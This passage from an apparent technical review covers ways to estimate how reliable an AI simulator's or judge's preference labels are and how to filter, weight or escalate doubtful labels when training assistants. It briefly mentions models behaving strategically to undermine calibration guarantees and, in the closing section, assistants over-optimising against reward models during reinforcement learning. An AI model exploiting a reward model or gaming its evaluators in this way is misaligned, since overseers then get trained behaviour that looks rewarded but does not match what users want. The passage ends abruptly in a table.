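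To compare GPT-4 with people, Dong and colleagues had crowd workers judge 300 OpinionQA items from the same descriptions, with three workers per item. The majority answer was right on 63.3% of the items, and GPT-4 was right on 62.3%. Among high-certainty items, GPT-4 was right on 38 of 48 (79%) and the crowd on 30 of 42 (71%). With so few items, the margin of error on that 8-point difference is about 18 points, which is too large to support the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 surpasses people when it is certain. The crowd workers were also guessing about strangers, so matching their accuracy is a weak test for a simulator that replaces the users themselves.

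These models are now old, and later work on personalised judging has moved to other questions. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gave a much smaller but newer model, Qwen3-4B, a description of each user and had it compare candidate texts in that user's style. It was right 49.9% of the time, which is chance, although "right" meant picking the text that shared more words with the user's own text, not matching a choice the user had made. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) replaces the description with examples of the person's earlier judgements, and first predicts whether the person would have any preference before predicting which. That first step could separate cases where the user doesn't mind from cases where the simulator can't tell, which a single certainty score mixes together.

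Newer tests on general AI judges are less encouraging about stated confidence. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared estimators for four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on three human preference datasets. Stated confidence had an AUC between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, so it separated correct judgments from incorrect ones no better than chance. But its ECE was lower than that of token probabilities in ten of the twelve, so choosing between the two by ECE would usually have favored stated confidence, even though it is useless for filtering.

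The wording of the question put to the judge may matter. Landesberg asked a judge for the probability that response A was better than B, on 490 pairs. A won 76% of the time when the judge gave it at least 80%, and 12% of the time when the judge gave it at most 20%. But A won more often at 40–60% than at 60–80%, so only the extreme answers were informative. The test determined the winner from scores stored with the dataset, not from fresh human choices.

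### Paying a model to abstain

A model can also decide for itself when to withhold an answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, combine three instructions in one prompt: state your confidence, follow a few principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and take account of announced payoffs. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering pays more than abstaining only when

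$$p-(1-p)>0.4,\quad\text{that is, } p>0.7$$

The *I-CALM* prompt leads to no real reward and doesn't change the model's weights. On factual questions, Zong and colleagues compared it with a plain threshold on stated confidence that let through the same number of answers. With *I-CALM*, the error rate among the answers given fell from 57.1% to 51.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 33.0% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but rose from 32.3% to 35.5% for GPT-5 mini. The paper reports an average gain of 28.7% in a measure of how well abstentions target errors, but this gain comes mostly from Llama.

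The models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for being wrong, so they did not behave as if they were solving the inequality. It is also unclear whether the method would work for preferences. Dong and colleagues let their judges declare a tie, but the judges rarely did, even on the essays, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% to 42% once ties counted as possible answers.

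### Token probability

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If a judge must answer "A" or "B", its confidence in A is the probability of "A" divided by the total for both:

$$\hat c(A)=\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

The division matters because a model also gives some probability to tokens that are not valid answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports that the division raised Gemma 3 4B's average AUC across seven tasks from 0.54 to 0.75. The estimator requires almost no extra computation, but it needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial APIs do not provide.

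In the experiments by Badshah and colleagues, token probability had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.80, far better than stated confidence. Token probability was also overconfident. In the top bin, Landesberg's judge gave A an average probability of 98%, but A won only 61% of the time. Across bins, the average gap between probability and win rate was 27 points for token probabilities and 12 points for the probabilities the judge stated in words.

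On factual questions, the two signals were much closer. Zong and colleagues collected both from GPT-4o mini on 14,267 questions and found a correlation of about 0.54. Both were badly overconfident, with ECEs of about 38 to 39 points for stated confidence and 41 to 42 for token probability. With Llama 3 8B, stated confidence filtered slightly better. When each method kept 45% of the answers, 57.1% of those kept by stated confidence were wrong, compared with 60.5% for token probability. Badshah and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to pairwise preferences, and it favours token probability. But the results vary enough between models and tasks that a team should compare both signals on its own reference set.

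When a judge model reasons in writing before giving a verdict, that reasoning usually determines whether it answers "A" or "B", so the probability of the final token is close to one. This probability measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning, which may be wrong.

When a simulator rates each reply separately, the gap between two ratings is another possible measure of uncertainty. Landesberg had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. Two similar responses got the same score 66.5% of the time, and the winning response's margin had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether the choice was right. A simulator often prefers one of two responses that it rated equally. When GPT-5 compared tied responses directly, it chose one in 98% of cases, with 78.5% accuracy.

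### How training distorts confidence

Ordinary pre-training and supervised fine-tuning reward a model for matching frequencies. Suppose users with a certain profile choose A 70% of the time. Supervised training on their choices minimises

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of answering A, and the minimum is at $p=0.7$. Reinforcement learning that pays for each correct guess maximises $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$ instead, which keeps growing until $p=1$. The model gets the most reward by always answering A, and its probability no longer contains the 70%.

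DPO has a similar effect for a different reason. Its loss multiplies differences in log-probability by $\beta$ and converts the results into preferences. With $\beta=0.1$, representing a 70–30 preference requires the log-odds between the two responses to shift by $\ln(7/3)/0.1\approx8.5$. If the odds were even before training, they are now about 4,800 to 1. The model can therefore fit the preference data perfectly and still generate one response over the other almost every time.

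Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks, which covered reading comprehension, common sense, news topics, maths and trivia:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The results for GRPO and DPO are milder than the abstract's claim that they "degraded confidence reliability". Both lowered the ECE, probably because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high, and only DPO lowered the AUC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that supervised training can repair confidence reliability than that preference training damages it.

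Xie and colleagues also used the model's confidence to decide when it should look up a document. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%. If a filter used the original model's confidence, moving its threshold would likewise hardly change how many judgements it keeps.

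Most role-playing simulators are chat models that have had preference training or reinforcement learning. A simulator fine-tuned on real users' choices should give more informative probabilities than these models do. This is still a prediction for preferences, because Xie and colleagues tested only questions with correct answers.

### Repeated sampling

Another approach is to run the same judge $N$ times with some randomness and count the votes. The confidence is the share won by the most common verdict:

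$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\max_{v}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[v_i=v]$$

Sampling the judge's answer $N$ times works without access to token probabilities but requires $N$ times as many judge calls. If the judge answers in a single token, sampling only gives a rough estimate of that token's probability. With a true probability of 70% and ten samples, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. Sampling is more useful for judges that reason before answering, because each run can take a different line of reasoning and the vote averages over them.

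Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 samples on such judges and got the best results with 10. On the human preference pairs, the ECE of this vote was 6.5 points for Qwen 32B, much better than the 19 points for its stated confidence. For Llama 70B, stated confidence did better, with an ECE of 12 points compared with 22 for the vote.

Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose a simulator has learned to prefer long answers and picks the longer one with probability 0.98, while real users would choose the shorter one. Ten samples will be unanimous 82% of the time, and the filter will then keep the wrong choice with full confidence. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the share of votes for the longer answer approaches 0.98 as $N$ grows, regardless of what users would choose. Raising the temperature makes the verdicts vary more, but they still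 come from a model with the same preference.

Radharapu and colleagues propose an estimator that does use outside information. They train a linear model, called a probe, on thousands of labelled judgements to predict whether the judge's verdict is right from its internal activations at the last token. Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On the human preference pairs, the probe's ECE was 7.7 points for Qwen 32B and 4.7 for Llama 70B, with about a tenth of the computation that sampling needs. If the activations differ when the judge is misled by length, a probe could learn to flag that error even when every sample repeats it, but the study didn't test this. On the easier RewardBench, the probe's estimates of the judge's accuracy were too low, and its ECE for Qwen was 10.6 points, against 2.7 for stated confidence.

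### Swapping the order of the responses

Many AI judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes last. Kirk and colleagues found this in simulated users too, more strongly than in people. Judging each pair in both orders exposes the bias. Badshah and colleagues average the probability of preferring response A over the two orders and compute the entropy of the result, which is highest when the average is 50%:

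$$\bar p=\tfrac12(p_{\text{fwd}}+p_{\text{rev}}),\qquad s=-\bar p\ln\bar p-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

If a judge gives 95% to whichever response comes first, $p_{\text{fwd}}$ is 0.95 and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is 0.05. The average is 0.5, so the uncertainty $s$ reaches its maximum of 0.69, even though either order alone would look like a confident judgement. If the judge instead gives A 95% in one order and 85% in the other, the average is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.33.

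The method needs two runs per pair and access to probabilities. Without the probabilities, one can still check whether both runs give the same verdict, but this discards how strong each preference was. Badshah and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities gave a better AUC than this check for every model and dataset they tried. On one benchmark, the gain over a single token probability ranged from 0.003 for Llama 3.1 70B (0.741 to 0.744) to 0.073 for Qwen2.5-14B (0.704 to 0.777).

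Swapping the order of the answers detects only errors that depend on position. A judge that prefers longer answers will choose the longer one in both orders, and the method will treat this consistency as confidence.

### Disagreement among models or personas

An ensemble replaces repeated runs of one model with different raters. If rater $k$ of $K$ gives response A the probability $p_k$, and $H$ is the entropy formula above, the uncertainty of the average splits into two parts:

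$$H(\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)+D$$

The first part measures each rater's own uncertainty, and $D$ measures how much the raters disagree. If five raters all give 60%, $D$ is zero. If three give 95% and the other two give 10% and 5%, the average is still 60%, but $D$ makes up two-thirds of the total. In the first case, the raters may have correctly learned that users are split. In the second, at least some of them lack knowledge. This interpretation holds only if the raters' probabilities are reasonably calibrated and their errors differ.

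Different models are the better source of raters, since their training differs at least in part. But Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behave alike, and $D$ stays small when all of them share a bias. Running several models also multiplies the compute needed, and their probabilities may not be comparable. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which combines AI judges into a jury, found that single judges often give inconsistent preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. For one small judge, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the exact probabilities added more noise than information. A ranking of summaries was more accurate when it used only which summary won each comparison (average correlation 0.36) than when it used the probabilities (0.33).

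A cheaper ensemble gives one model several persona descriptions. Badshah and colleagues tested a version with five personas, each built from five example judgements, and used the majority's share as the confidence. Its AUC was lower than that of a single token probability in all six comparisons. Their results for Qwen2.5-14B on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, show how the estimators compare on the same data:

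| Estimator | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.114 | 0.476 |
| Token probability | 0.207 | 0.697 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 0.177 | 0.680 |
| Five personas' vote | 0.176 | 0.608 |
| Average probability over both orders | 0.169 | 0.744 |

The personas may have done poorly partly because five votes can produce only three levels of confidence: 60%, 80% and 100%. All five personas also run on the same model, so a bias in that model can affect every vote.

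When personas represent different users, disagreement between them can reflect different preferences rather than uncertainty. A student and a lawyer may want different answers to the same question, and a good simulator should reproduce that difference. A filter that drops those cases would remove examples that could train the assistant to adapt to its user. For a simulator of one particular person, it makes more sense to hold the persona fixed and vary the model.

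### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when the model makes a judgement. Each of $T$ passes then uses a slightly different network, and the spread of their probabilities serves as the uncertainty:

$$\bar p=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\bar p)^2$$

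This imitates an ensemble without training several models, but it still takes $T$ passes and requires access to the model's internals. Many large language models are trained with little or no dropout, and switching units off in them may measure how fragile the network is rather than what it has failed to learn. All the passes also share the same training data, so a bias learned from that data will tend to appear in all of them. Neither Badshah and colleagues nor Radharapu and colleagues included the method in their comparisons, and its value for simulated preferences is unproven. Ensembles of reward models serve a related purpose during reinforcement learning.

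### Conformal prediction

All these estimators produce a number without any promise about how many errors a given threshold lets through. Conformal prediction adds one by comparing the number with labels from real people. It takes $n$ labelled pairs and gives each an error score, for example one minus the probability that the simulator gave to the response the user chose. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, it finds the cut-off $\hat q$, the score at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ when sorted from smallest to largest. For a new pair $x$, the prediction set contains every response whose score would fall within the cut-off:

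$$C(x)=\{y: 1-\hat p(y|x)\le\hat q\}$$

With 200 labelled pairs and $\alpha=0.1$, the cut-off is the 181st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes any response to which the simulator gives a probability of at least 30%. A judgement of 80–20 then produces a set with one response, and a judgement of 60–40 produces a set with both, which amounts to "can't tell". On average, the set will contain the user's choice at least 90% of the time.

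This guarantee applies to the overall error rate, but a team would train on only the sets with one response, where the error rate can be higher. A set with both responses always includes the correct one, so all the errors fall on the single-response sets. If half the sets contain both responses, up to 20% of the single-response sets can be wrong while the overall error rate stays at 10%.

Badshah and colleagues therefore control the error rate among accepted judgements directly. They choose the loosest uncertainty threshold at which the labelled pairs satisfy

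$$\sum_{i\,\text{accepted}}(E_i-\alpha)\le-1$$

where $E_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 100 accepted pairs, at most 9 may be wrong. The −1 is a safety margin for the next, unseen judgement. In their tests with this target, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted judgements were wrong. The guarantee holds for any estimator, but a poor one makes the filter reject more, because it can't separate the errors from the rest.

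When a simulator rates responses instead of choosing between two, an interval such as "between 3 and 5" can show how uncertain the rating is. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds such intervals for a single AI judge, and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) builds them for several judges together. On a five-point scale, an interval from 1 to 5 means the rating carries no usable information.

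Conformal prediction uses human labels, so it can account for errors that every model shares. If a simulator is confidently wrong about long answers, those errors appear in the labelled pairs and tighten the threshold. But the guarantee holds only on average, so an overall error rate of 10% can mean 5% for one group of users and 30% for a smaller one.

It also assumes that the labelled and new pairs are exchangeable, meaning they could have come in any order from the same pool. Training breaks this assumption because the updated assistant writes responses that the old pool did not contain. Badshah and colleagues list distribution shift and strategic behaviour by models among the threats to their guarantee. A threshold set before training is therefore valid only for the assistant before training, and keeping the guarantee requires new human labels on the updated assistant's responses.

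## Choosing what to drop, down-weight or send to a person

A team with a confidence score for every simulated preference can drop the doubtful ones, train on them with less weight, or pay people to judge them. The right choice depends on how quickly the error rate rises as confidence falls. This relationship differs between simulators and tasks, so the team has to measure it.

### Plotting error against coverage

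The reference set contains both the simulator's choice and the real user's choice for each pair. The team sorts these pairs from most to least confident and moves a threshold $t$ down the list. At each step, it records the coverage (the share of judgements the filter keeps) and the error rate among the kept judgements:

$$\mathrm{cov}(t)=\frac{n_t}{n},\qquad \mathrm{err}(t)=\frac{k_t}{n_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $n_t$ is the number with confidence of at least $t$, and $k_t$ is the number of those that the simulator got wrong. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the curve of error against coverage is flat and no threshold helps. If confidence ranks judgements well, the curve starts low and rises to the simulator's overall error rate at full coverage.

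Suppose a simulator has made 10,000 comparisons, of which 72% are right, and its curve on the reference set implies these numbers:

| Coverage | Error rate among kept | Wrong judgements kept | Right judgements dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 2,800 | 0 |
| 80% | 23% | 1,840 | 1,040 |
| 50% | 16% | 800 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 8% | 160 | 5,360 |

Keeping only the more confident half of the judgements cuts the errors from 2,800 to 800. It also discards 3,000 correct judgements, because the other half is right 60% of the time.

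The average error rate understates how often the judgements added at higher coverage are wrong. Going from 50% to 80% coverage raises the average only from 16% to 23%, but 35% of the 3,000 added judgements are wrong. Of the last 2,000 judgements, 48% are wrong, which is hardly better than flipping a coin, so dropping them loses almost no useful signal.

### Fixing the threshold

There is no general rule for how much label error is tolerable. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small models on preferences with a controlled share of wrong labels. While fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more points of error lowered the trained model's win rate against the original model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Filtering therefore helps less when 28%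 of a simulator's labels are wrong than when 45% are. A team can check this on its own task by training briefly at two or three filtering thresholds and comparing the resulting assistants.

Suppose the team tolerates an error rate of up to 20%. Its reference set has 1,000 pairs, of which 500 pass the threshold, and 80 of those are wrong. The observed error rate is 16%, and a one-sided 95% binomial bound puts the true rate below about 19%, so the threshold is acceptable. With a reference set of 200 pairs and the same proportions, 100 would pass and 16 of those would be wrong. The observed rate would still be 16%, but the bound would be about 23%, so the team couldn't rule out an error rate above 20%.

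These bounds hold for a threshold chosen in advance, but not for one picked because it looked best among twenty candidates. One solution is to choose the threshold on half of the reference set and test it once on the other half.

Another option is to test thresholds in a fixed order. The team starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step, and uses the last one before the bound first exceeds 20%. The starting threshold has to keep enough pairs, because even 13 pairs with no errors give a bound just over 20%.

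The team then freezes the threshold and checks it on fresh pairs, which should contain responses from the current assistant. The team needs to repeat this check as training changes the assistant.

### Dropping, weighting or asking

Dropping doubtful judgements is the simplest option and works with any training method that uses preference pairs. But it discards a judgement just below the confidence threshold and gives full weight to one just above it.

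Weighting avoids this sharp cut-off. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, so that $\sigma(\beta h)$ is the probability of the chosen response winning according to the assistant. A team can multiply the loss by a weight $w$ or replace the label with a probability $p$:

$$L_w=-w\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad L_p=-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

The weight $w$ makes the training steps smaller without changing their direction. The loss keeps falling as the assistant's preference gets stronger, so enough passes over a doubtful pair can still teach it an extreme preference. The soft label $p$ changes the target, so with $p=0.6$ the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)=0.6$, and training lowers $\sigma(\beta h)$ if it rises above that. A soft label therefore suits a question on which 40% of users want the other response, provided that the 60% is well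 calibrated.

Treating judgements as independent votes on a single question gives a rough idea of how small a weight should be. The best weight for each vote is its log-odds of being right, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 1.66 for a judgement that is 84% likely to be right and 0.41 for one that is 60% likely, so about four doubtful votes count as much as one confident vote. Training is more complicated than a vote, and the rule fails when the errors are not independent. If the doubtful judgements share a bias towards long answers, giving them a quarter of the weight only slows the learning of that bias.

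Sending a doubtful comparison to a person replaces its label with a new one. If people in the example above matched the intended user's choice 90% of the time, having them judge all 5,000 doubtful comparisons would cut the errors among them from 2,000 to 500. The team would then have 10,000 comparisons with 13% errors, instead of the 5,000 with 16% errors left by dropping the doubtful ones. But it would have to pay for 5,000 human judgements.

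Human labels help only if the people know the answer. In a study by Dong and colleagues, crowd workers guessed strangers' survey answers correctly on only 63% of items, so sending them judgements that are already 60% right would gain almost nothing. The user, or someone with similar preferences, is the right person to ask about individual taste, but an expert may be better for questions of fact.

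A team should also reserve some of its human review for a random sample of the judgements it keeps. If people see only doubtful judgements, the team will never discover errors made with high confidence. A sample of 200 kept judgements with 16% errors has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to notice if the error rate doubles during training.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combines thresholds with escalation from cheap AI judges to stronger ones. A cheap judge goes first, and if its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. The method sets the thresholds with the fixed-order procedure described above and guarantees that

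$$P(\text{verdict matches the person's}\mid\text{the system gives a verdict})\ge 1-\alpha$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of the labelled pairs. This is stronger than the guarantee from Badshah and colleagues, which holds on average over possible labelled sets, so that any one unlucky set may give a threshold that is too loose. With $\delta=0.05$, at most one labelled set in twenty would do so.

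Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on a part of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the pairs. A team could send the remaining pairs to people. The test covered AI judges of chatbot answers, but it included no simulated users and no assistant trained on the verdicts. Like the guarantee from Badshah and colleagues, this one needs new human labels once the assistant has changed.

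### Whose preferences a filter removes

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons represent users from a minority group, and only 200 of those are among the 5,000 the filter keeps. The group's share of the training data falls from 10% to 4%, even though the filter uses no information about groups. This can happen when the simulator's training data contained few such users, which lowers its confidence for them.

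The remaining comparisons may also be less accurate for this group. If 40% of the 200 are wrong and 15% of the other 4,800 are wrong, the overall error rate is only 16%.

To bring the group back to 10%, the team could have suitable people judge about 333 of its 800 discarded comparisons. It could instead count each of the 200 comparisons it kept 2.67 times, which requires no new judgments but also multiplies their errors. The group's choices were easiest to predict on those 200, possibly because the majority would have chosen the same response. A lower threshold for the group would recover more of its distinctive preferences, but the labels would be less reliable.

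Filters also remove questions on which users disagree. With a well-calibrated simulator, any confidence threshold above 60% drops every question on which users split 60–40, although training with soft labels could use these questions.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar loss for types of task. They filtered several preference datasets by prompt quality and a reward model's scores, then combined what remained. Requests for information made up 28.5% of the result, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, the largest original dataset (elsewhere the paper puts this figure at 38%). Reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Combining the datasets caused some of this change, but it shows how far filtering for quality can shift the mix of tasks a model is trained on.

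### When filtering improved the trained model

Direct evidence about filtering would come from training one assistant on all of a simulated user's preferences and another on a filtered set, then testing both with people. The available training experiments instead used preferences labelled by reward models and AI judges, plus some existing human labels.

The study by Gao and colleagues gives the clearest account of when filtering can work, because they introduced the errors themselves. They treated a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the truth. A 770-million-parameter model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, and the researchers corrupted the labels in three ways:

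- Random noise flipped every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise flipped the labels of close pairs more often than those of clear ones.
- Gaussian noise added a random amount to each response's reward before comparing the two, to imitate a reward model with imperfect knowledge.

They then trained with DPO only on the pairs above a confidence threshold. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs and still improved the trained model on both tasks at every noise rate. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the model worse.

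Filtering did not help against random noise. A pair's confidence depended on the gap between its two rewards, and random flips are as common in pairs with a wide gap as in close ones. Stochastic noise flips labels more often in close pairs, so dropping those pairs removed many errors. At the setting that made 20% of summary labels wrong, a pair with a reward gap of 0.5 had a 36% chance of a wrong label, while one with a gap of 3 had a 3% chance.

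This is a best case for filtering, because the confidence came from the true reward model, which a real team does not have, and because none of the three kinds of noise was a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers. Gao and colleagues also tried stronger regularization, including a larger $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its starting point, but it did not reduce the harm from noise.

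Djuhera and colleagues used an independent reward model to check five public collections of preference pairs, whose labels came partly from people and partly from AI. In four of the collections, the reward model's rankings conflicted with 20–30% of the labels. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each collection, with and without the conflicting pairs. Removing those pairs raised the average score across 14 benchmarks in all ten comparisons, by 0.46 to 1.54 points. The benchmarks cover subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge, and mostly check answers without using a model as a judge, so the gains are unlikely to come from training towards the reward model's preferences.

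The same filter looked much worse in another of their experiments, which combined all five collections into a mixture. With only the reward filter applied to the mixture, Llama averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 on unfiltered TuluDPO, and its score on a difficult maths benchmark fell from 22.7 to 13.8. Llama averaged 56.0 with the full recipe, which also selected prompts by quality and task. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the earlier experiment compared each collection with a cleaned version of itself, while this one compared a mixture that included weaker collections with the best single collection. Removing disputed labels can help but still not make up for a poor choice of tasks.

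*Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter inside a training loop. In each round, a model answered new prompts, a reward model ranked the answers, and a separate estimator measured how certain each ranking was, using Monte Carlo dropout. The next round trained mostly on the certain pairs, plus a few uncertain ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers with a reference, the resulting model won 13.04% of the time, compared with 10.84% without the estimator and 9.12% for ordinary DPO on the starting data. The estimator therefore accounts for a little over half of the improvement over DPO.

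In maths, the estimator mainly kept the loop from making results worse. On the difficult maths benchmark, ordinary training gave 55.8%, the loop without the estimator 54.7%, and the full method 56.3%. Filtering may matter more in a loop than in a single pass because errors from one round affect the data for the next.

This paper's details need some caution. It gives 13.04% as the result of both the first and third rounds. It also describes a soft label for uncertain pairs, but the printed formula gives the reversed preference at least half the weight on every pair. Training with that formula would never favour the response labelled better, so the code must have differed. Removing the soft label lowered the AlpacaEval score only to 12.70%, which suggests that most of the estimator's benefit came from choosing the pairs.

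Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, kept all the answer pairs and weighted each by the reliability of its two answers, not of the preference between them. They used conformal prediction, calibrated on 100 examples per dataset, to sort answers into sets by how typical they are of what the model would write. Each pair got one of three weights depending on its answers' sets. Across three models, three datasets and two training methods, the weighting raised the scores GPT-4o gave the trained models by 0.31 to 1.62 points out of 100.

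The weighting did better in all eighteen comparisons, but the gains were small, and a model can give a typical answer that is wrong. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues also tried using the AI judge's stated confidence as the weight, and this did worse than training with no weights. Stated confidence also did poorly in the tests by Badshah and colleagues. Weighting by a poor confidence score adds noise to training.

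### Adding a second filter

Passing the data through another judge might catch the remaining errors. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) tested this in *PADMÉ* on customer-service conversations with a simulated user. For each task, they instructed the agent to behave well in one conversation and worse in the other, for example by being less friendly. They labelled the conversation that was meant to be better as the preferred one. Two AI judges then filtered the pairs in turn, each removing those where it disagreed with the label.

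Six people judged a sample of 150 pairs, three people per pair, and Chang and colleagues compared the labels with the majority vote:

| Filter | Pairs kept | Labels matching the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 73.3% |
| First judge | 114 | 84.2% |
| Both judges | 104 | 84.6% |

The first judge removed 22 wrong labels and 14 right ones, and the second removed only 2 wrong labels and 8 right ones. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the second judge's accuracy, but adding it did little to improve the data. The 16 wrong labels that remained had passed both judges, as one would expect if models share some errors. The second judge was also the model that wrote the agent's instructions, so its approval was not fully independent.

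When the judges rejected a pair, the researchers generated new conversations for the same task and tried again, up to twice. These retries produced 230 of the final 1,000 pairs. The human check covered only first attempts, so the 84.6% figure may not apply to the retried pairs, both because the judges had already rejected a pair on the same task and because each retry gave them another chance to accept a wrong label.

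This is the only one of the five filtering and weighting experiments to use a simulated user. The simulator generated the customer's messages but no ratings. Chang and colleagues used the pairs to test AI judges, not to train an assistant.

### Difficult examples can teach more

Active learning methods choose which examples to label, often selecting those a model is least certain about. This is compatible with filtering because a person, not the simulator, supplies the label. A comparison can be worth sending to a person even when the simulator's guess is too uncertain to train on.

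A pair can also be difficult for the assistant rather than the simulator. DPO weights each pair's gradient by one minus the probability that the assistant already gives to the label. A probability of 95% gives a weight of 0.05, while 30% gives 0.70, which is 14 times as large. A pair that is hard for the assistant but easy for the simulator therefore teaches the assistant a lot and has a reliable label. Filtering by the simulator's confidence keeps such pairs, whereas filtering by the assistant's confidence would remove them.

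Relaxing a filter on prompt quality seemed to help in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments. When they added 3,000 information and reasoning tasks with prompts of only average quality, the benchmark average rose from 55.4 to 56.0 for Llama and from 61.6 to 62.1 for Qwen. This is weak evidence about doubtful labels, because the preferred answers still scored well with the reward model even though the prompts were weaker. The reported share of information requests also rose from 33.4% to 38.7%, but adding 3,000 examples to 187,000 can raise it by only about one point. Either the datasets differed in some other way or one of the figures is wrong.

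A filter that drops unreliable labels can also drop the most informative pairs. Chang and colleagues had 25 models score the conversations in their dataset. The models ranked a bad conversation below an acceptable one 73% of the time, but an acceptable one below a good one only 63% of the time. If a simulator is also less accurate on the second kind of comparison, and its confidence reflects this, a filter will mostly keep comparisons that include a bad response. An assistant that rarely gives bad responses has little to learn from those.

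Training with and without the doubtful pairs, with the labels unchanged, can settle the conflict for a particular dataset. Gao and colleagues did this with artificial noise and found that dropping the doubtful pairs helped until the filter became too strict. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept a few uncertain pairs but never tested their method without them, so the effect of keeping them is unknown.

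Disagreement between the assistant and the simulator can also help decide which pairs to send to people. When the simulator is confident in one response and the assistant strongly prefers the other, the pair produces one of the largest updates in training. That update either corrects an important mistake in the assistant or introduces one. A confidence filter lets both cases through, so these pairs are a good use of human labels.

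## Penalising uncertain rewards during reinforcement learning

A confidence threshold is easiest to use when the training data stays the same. With DPO, a team can collect its preference pairs, drop the doubtful ones and train on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new conversations at every step and the simulator rates them immediately, so there is no finished dataset to filter. The team could keep applying the threshold it chose before training, but that threshold was based on conversations with an earlier version of the assistant.

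Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that reward models with similar accuracy on held-out data can disagree about new outputs. They trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, varying only the random seeds. They used five seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning each pretrained model. On held-out pairs from the original data, the 25 models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. After reinforcement learning against one of the reward models, the models disagreed even more about how to rank the new summaries, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original language model was weak.

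Checking these models before training would not have given a team reason to distrust any of them. The alternative is to estimate the uncertainty of each new rating during training and lower the reward when that uncertainty is high. Any uncertainty estimator for single judgements could work, but most of the research uses disagreement within an ensemble.

### Combining several ratings into one reward

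Suppose $k$ raters give response $y$ in conversation $x$ the rewards $R_1$ to $R_k$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them, namely the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

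Here are three responses, each scored by three raters, with $\lambda=1$. Response C is in truth bad.

| Response | Ratings | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.648 |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.598 |
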